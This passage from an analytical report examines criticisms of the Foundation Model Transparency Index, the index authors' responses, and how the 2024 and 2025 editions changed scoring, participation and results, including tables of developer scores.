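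The request for error bars is fair. The scorers' 148 initial disagreements come to about 15 per developer. If each disagreement had been settled by a coin toss, the standard deviation of a developer's total would be √(14.8 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about two points. This probably overstates the noise from disagreements, because often one scorer had missed a document. It also leaves out any mistakes both scorers made. Even so, the one-point gaps between Llama 2 and BLOOMZ and between GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion 2 are too small to mean much. The 17-point gap between BLOOMZ and Claude 2 is much harder to explain by chance.

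Both versions of the critique also state that the index team did not report how much scores changed after companies responded, but the team did report the average change. The critics suggested recording every change publicly, along with the arguments and the name of whoever approved it. Such a record would have shown whether Hugging Face had already raised the hardware point, but it would have conflicted with the team's promise of confidentiality.

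The paper contains some errors that the critics did not mention. Its summary says open developers had higher averages in 17 of the 23 groups of indicators, but the results section gives 15, which matches the published scores. The summary also says no company scored on copyright mitigations, but the table gives BLOOMZ that point. Neither mistake affects the totals.

### How the index's authors replied

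Apart from the private correspondence, the clearest reply is an undated exchange in the comments on the launch post in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. A commenter identified only as Nathan saw a fundamental flaw in an index that placed Llama 2 and BLOOMZ so close to GPT-4. One of the index authors agreed that open developers were far ahead on details of training, but said the team had wanted a broader view of transparency that included downstream impact. Nathan replied that the index should still separate models with downloadable weights from the rest, because people who did not look closely would misread the results.

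Lambert also reported that Shayne Longpre, one of the index authors, had privately acknowledged flaws in the method. According to Lambert, the team had preferred to do something about transparency despite the potential problems. His second-hand account doesn't specify the flaws.

It is unclear whether the team ever publicly answered the critique. In the 2024 description of its GitHub repository, Foundation Model Transparency Index, the team calls its scores "the only validated scores". That would exclude the critics' 85%, but the description does not mention the critique.

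When Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) published *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they added one relevant paragraph, on "uneven costs", to the original seven on limitations. In it, they acknowledge that companies with larger legal teams or more staff to write documentation are likely to score better, and they caution against focusing too much on the results to the detriment of particular companies.

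This is close to the critics' charge that the index was a "pay-to-win game" for companies that could afford to hire documentation writers. The authors don't credit the critique, and the journal's reviewers may have asked for the addition. Larger companies didn't consistently score higher in 2023, since Amazon came last and Hugging Face, a startup, came second. The journal version also repeats the original averages for open developers, so the authors appear to have left BLOOMZ's score for its hardware owner at zero. Giving it that point would have raised the upstream average from 53% to 54%.

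## What did the 2024 and 2025 editions change, and do their results bear out the critique?

The critics expected companies to learn how to score well without becoming more open. In the revision on the EleutherAI blog, they cited Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They predicted that the "pay-to-win game" would favour established companies over new companies and independent researchers, because established companies already have the staff to write something about every indicator, useful or not.

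In its 2023 paper, the index team had similarly warned that companies can turn transparency into a game or use it to distract from questions about their power, which is known as transparency-washing. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) reprinted both warnings. The critics complained that the team had published a scorecard anyway, and had even shown that a company could reach 82 points by copying what others already disclosed.

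### The 2024 edition

For the second edition, published in May 2024, the team kept the same 100 indicators and scoring standards. The main change was that developers now submitted a transparency report answering each indicator, which could include information they had never published. The team contacted 19 developers, and 14 took part. Cohere and Inflection, which had both scored below average in 2023, declined.

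The mean score rose from 37 to 58 and the top score from 54 to 85. StarCoder, a code-writing model from BigCode, an open scientific collaboration supported by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, earned the top score, including all 32 upstream points. No one had scored on four of the data indicators in 2023, including those on copyright and personal information, and StarCoder was the only model to score on them this time.

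This counts against the critics' prediction, since an open collaboration very like BigScience got the top score on an index where they expected open projects to do badly. It doesn't settle the argument over BLOOMZ, though. StarCoder's 85 happens to match the critics' revised score for BLOOMZ, but StarCoder is a different model with its own documentation. Two companies also backed BigCode, so its success is weak evidence of how a project with no corporate support would score. The paper discloses that Shayne Longpre, one of the index authors, had worked on projects affiliated with BigCode.

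Aleph Alpha and AI21 Labs, both startups, came next. Google scored 47 and Amazon 41. Bommasani and colleagues thank ten people at Google for their help and only three at AI21 Labs, which scored 75, though these counts are a crude measure of effort. But the lowest score, 33, went to a startup, Adept.

### Was the new information worth having?

On average, developers disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to their scores. Without those points the mean score would have been about 44, so new disclosures account for roughly two thirds of the rise since 2023. The rest comes from differences in which companies and models were scored, and probably also from documents that the team's searches had missed.

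Some of the new information was substantial. Six companies disclosed for the first time how much computing they used to train their models, and four disclosed how much energy. Writer, a startup that sells AI to businesses, reported training on 1,024 Nvidia A100 processors for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitting 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Outsiders can check figures like these. Writer also reported a total of 910,000 processor-hours, but running 1,024 processors for 74 days comes to about 1.8 million. The team published the numbers without comment, so a point for disclosure doesn't mean that anyone has verified the information.

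Other points required less disclosure. Companies gave the most new information about data labour, largely because several stated that they did not use outside workers. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its text detector and that its detection commitments covered only audio and images for now, and GPT-4's score rose by one point.

AI21 Labs is the best test of the critics' argument because the team scored the same model, Jurassic-2, in both years. Its score rose from 25 to 75. The model had not changed, so the whole gain came from documentation, but this included the model's first model card (a standard summary document) and figures for computing, energy and emissions, which a disclosure index is supposed to reward.

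The critics were right that companies would answer the easy questions first. Twelve of the 14 developers described their model's risks, but only five had evaluated unintentional harm and four intentional harm. Scores for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. No developer scored points for disclosing market sectors, the number of people affected, usage reports or geographic statistics. Bommasani and colleagues themselves observe that developers sometimes disclose only the least onerous items in a group.

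### The 2025 edition

The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. It explains that earlier editions sometimes gave points for "disclosures that were not useful". For example, developers could score by describing a language model as capable of "text generation". They now have to list the capabilities they specifically trained for after the initial training.

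Participation fell sharply. Only seven of the 23 companies the team contacted wrote reports. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The team used public information to write reports for six other companies it considered too important to leave out.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Weights in 2025 | Author of 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Open | Company |
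| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Open | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Closed | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Closed | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Closed | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Open | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Open | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Open | Index team |
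| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Closed | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Closed | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Closed | Index team |

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented this as a decline in transparency. Much of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49, a drop of six points rather than 17. The average for the seven that wrote their own reports both times fell only from 56 to 54, even though the questions were harder in 2025. The fall in the overall mean is therefore weak evidence that companies in general disclosed less.

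Some companies clearly became less open. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but no longer named one. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and stopped saying how many processors it had used. Mistral's flagship changed from a model with downloadable weights to one without. In 2024, AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data and its energy use for Jurassic-2, but it gave neither for its newer model, Jamba.

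### How the open developers split

The five open developers averaged 50 points and the eight closed ones averaged 35. But among the open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The closed developers had a higher median than the open ones, 37 points to 32.

The three low scorers fall well short of the critics' own standard, which includes open data and evaluation procedures as well as weights. None of them gave outsiders access to its training data or described the data well enough for others to recreate it. The critics might still see the low scores as more evidence that the index undervalues weights, and DeepSeek did tell researchers a good deal about its model, earning three of the four points for model information.

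IBM comes much closer to that standard. It released the weights of its model, Granite 3.3, along with code to train and run it. According to Stanford HAI, IBM was also the only company to describe its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give external parties such as auditors access to that data. IBM disclosed that the model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data.

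IBM also wrote its disclosures with the index in mind. Wan and colleagues note that almost all of them copy the format of sample answers the index team had supplied. Aiming for the score seems to have produced real information here, though Goodhart's law warns against relying on that outcome. Wan and colleagues declare that the two Stanford AI centres behind the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the results.

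### Did companies pay to win?

In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25. Companies also gained an average of 9.7 points by replying to the team's initial scores, compared with one or two in 2023, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in.

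That supports part of the pay-to-win charge, but another possible explanation is that companies willing to disclose more are also more willing to write a report. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something, such as its weights or code, which the index team could find without the company's help. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5.

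This gap is proportionally larger than it looks, because every company scored on two of the six, the change log and terms of use. On the other four, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5. The companies that wrote reports were therefore noticeably more open to begin with, though probably not by enough to explain a twofold difference in total scores. Writing a report also let them reveal things no outsider could have found, such as how they organise their staff. Thirteen companies are too few to tell how much each explanation contributes.

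The prediction that large companies would score higher holds up less well. Under the paper's grouping, the six established technology firms averaged 41 and the seven startups 40, and both groups had a median of 35. Counting xAI as a startup gives the established firms a lead of 46 to 37, but IBM accounts for all of it. Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all wrote their own reports and surely had enough staff to do so, but none scored above 41. Amazon acknowledged on 33 indicators that it did not disclose the information, and Google did the same on 30, citing trade secrets among other reasons.

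The type of customer predicted scores better. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so may want to know more about it first. In this sense, scoring well had a commercial reward, though not the one the critics had in mind. Amazon, the fourth company in this group, scored only 39, so the incentive is hardly decisive.

Taking part in the index may be a burden for small projects. One company declined to take part in 2025 because its team was too busy. But the 2025 scores cannot show whether independent researchers are at a disadvantage, because the index's team excluded them.

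### What became of the critics' requests?

The critics wanted more credit for releasing weights and data, but the 2025 edition did not directly give it. A developer can earn three points out of 100 for these, as in 2023: one for open weights, one for giving a third party direct access to the data, and one for describing the data well enough that outsiders could replicate it. A developer can earn the access point without releasing the data to the public.

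The surrounding questions did move closer to what the critics wanted. Developers can now earn a point for releasing code to train and run the model, though only IBM earned it. An evaluation now counts as reproducible only if the developer releases the code and prompts. IBM and AI21 Labs met this standard for capability evaluations, only IBM met it for risk evaluations, and no developer met it for mitigation evaluations.

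The easy points that the critics objected to in GPT-4's score are also gone. A developer now gets a single point for stating a model's input and output types, and only if it also discloses the model's size, components and architecture. OpenAI, Google and four others scored nothing on model information in 2025.

The critics' second request, for questions that suit openly released models, was only partly met. The team dropped the indicators on market sectors, people affected, appeals and government inquiries, all of which the critics had faulted. Some questions about customers now cover only the channels for which a developer has usage data. If another company holds the information, the developer can get the point by saying so and naming that company, which answers the complaint about energy use on rented computers. This helps less with downloaded copies of a model, where there may be no company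 to name.

In 2024, several companies asked for some indicators to count as "not applicable", but the yes-or-no scoring did not allow it. The 2025 edition added indicators that only make sense for an organisation with employees and products, such as questions about its organisation chart, whistleblower policy and monthly user numbers for its leading products.

The critics had argued that research projects need different criteria. The 2025 edition instead excludes non-profit and academic developers because their practices "naturally differ from profit-seeking companies". This avoids penalising a project like BLOOMZ for lacking a customer service department, but it also keeps non-profits such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI out of the ranking, however much they disclose. Wan and colleagues now describe the index as a measure of AI companies, which is close to the label the critics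 asked for, although the name still refers to models.

The team has become more open about score changes, but not as open as the critics wanted. The published reports contain companies' answers, and since 2024 they have also shown where a useful disclosure did not earn a point. The 2025 paper reports how much scores rose on average after companies replied. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper describes the public log of changes that the critics suggested, and the scores still have no error bars.

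The 2025 edition also produced evidence for the critics' warning that keyword searches were an unreliable way to find documents, which had been hard to test. For the six reports the team wrote itself, it compared its own searches with those of an AI agent built on Claude 4. The agent found additional relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found more than the agent on eight. Not every find would have changed a score, and experts had to remove irrelevant material that the agent returned. Still, the human searchers missed a lot, and the team had relied on human searches alone in 2023.

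It is unclear whether the critique influenced these changes, since neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper cites it. Wan and colleagues attribute the new indicators to recent research, changes in the industry and what they learned from the first two editions, including from conversations with companies. They thank Nathan Lambert, one of the critics, for reviewing the 2025 indicators, but don't say what he recommended or whether they adopted it.

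### The advisory board and the index's influence on law

The index now has an advisory board, which the team thanks in both later papers. Its members are the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the legal scholar Daniel Ho, the political philosopher Danielle Allen, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a non-profit that develops public evaluations of AI. According to the 2025 results page, the board advises on how to measure transparency, calculate scores and present the findings. The team would have benefited from this outside advice in 2023, but none of the five is there to represent developers of open models.

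The critics thought lawmakers were unlikely to adopt the index wholesale but would probably be influenced by it. Wan and colleagues make the stronger claim that policymakers incorporated the 2023 index into the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. They quote no provision of either text to support this, so the claim rests on their own account. In the 2024 paper's introduction, the team had mentioned both only as examples of governments requiring disclosure.

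The links with the EU's later work are better documented. Rishi Bommasani was one of 13 independent experts who wrote the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act. The EU's work also had some influence on the index, because the team designed its 2025 data indicators to match the EU's template for public summaries of training data. Wan and colleagues expected scores to rise from 2026 because developers would be legally required to publish those summaries.

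No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) is the journal publication of the 2025 edition.
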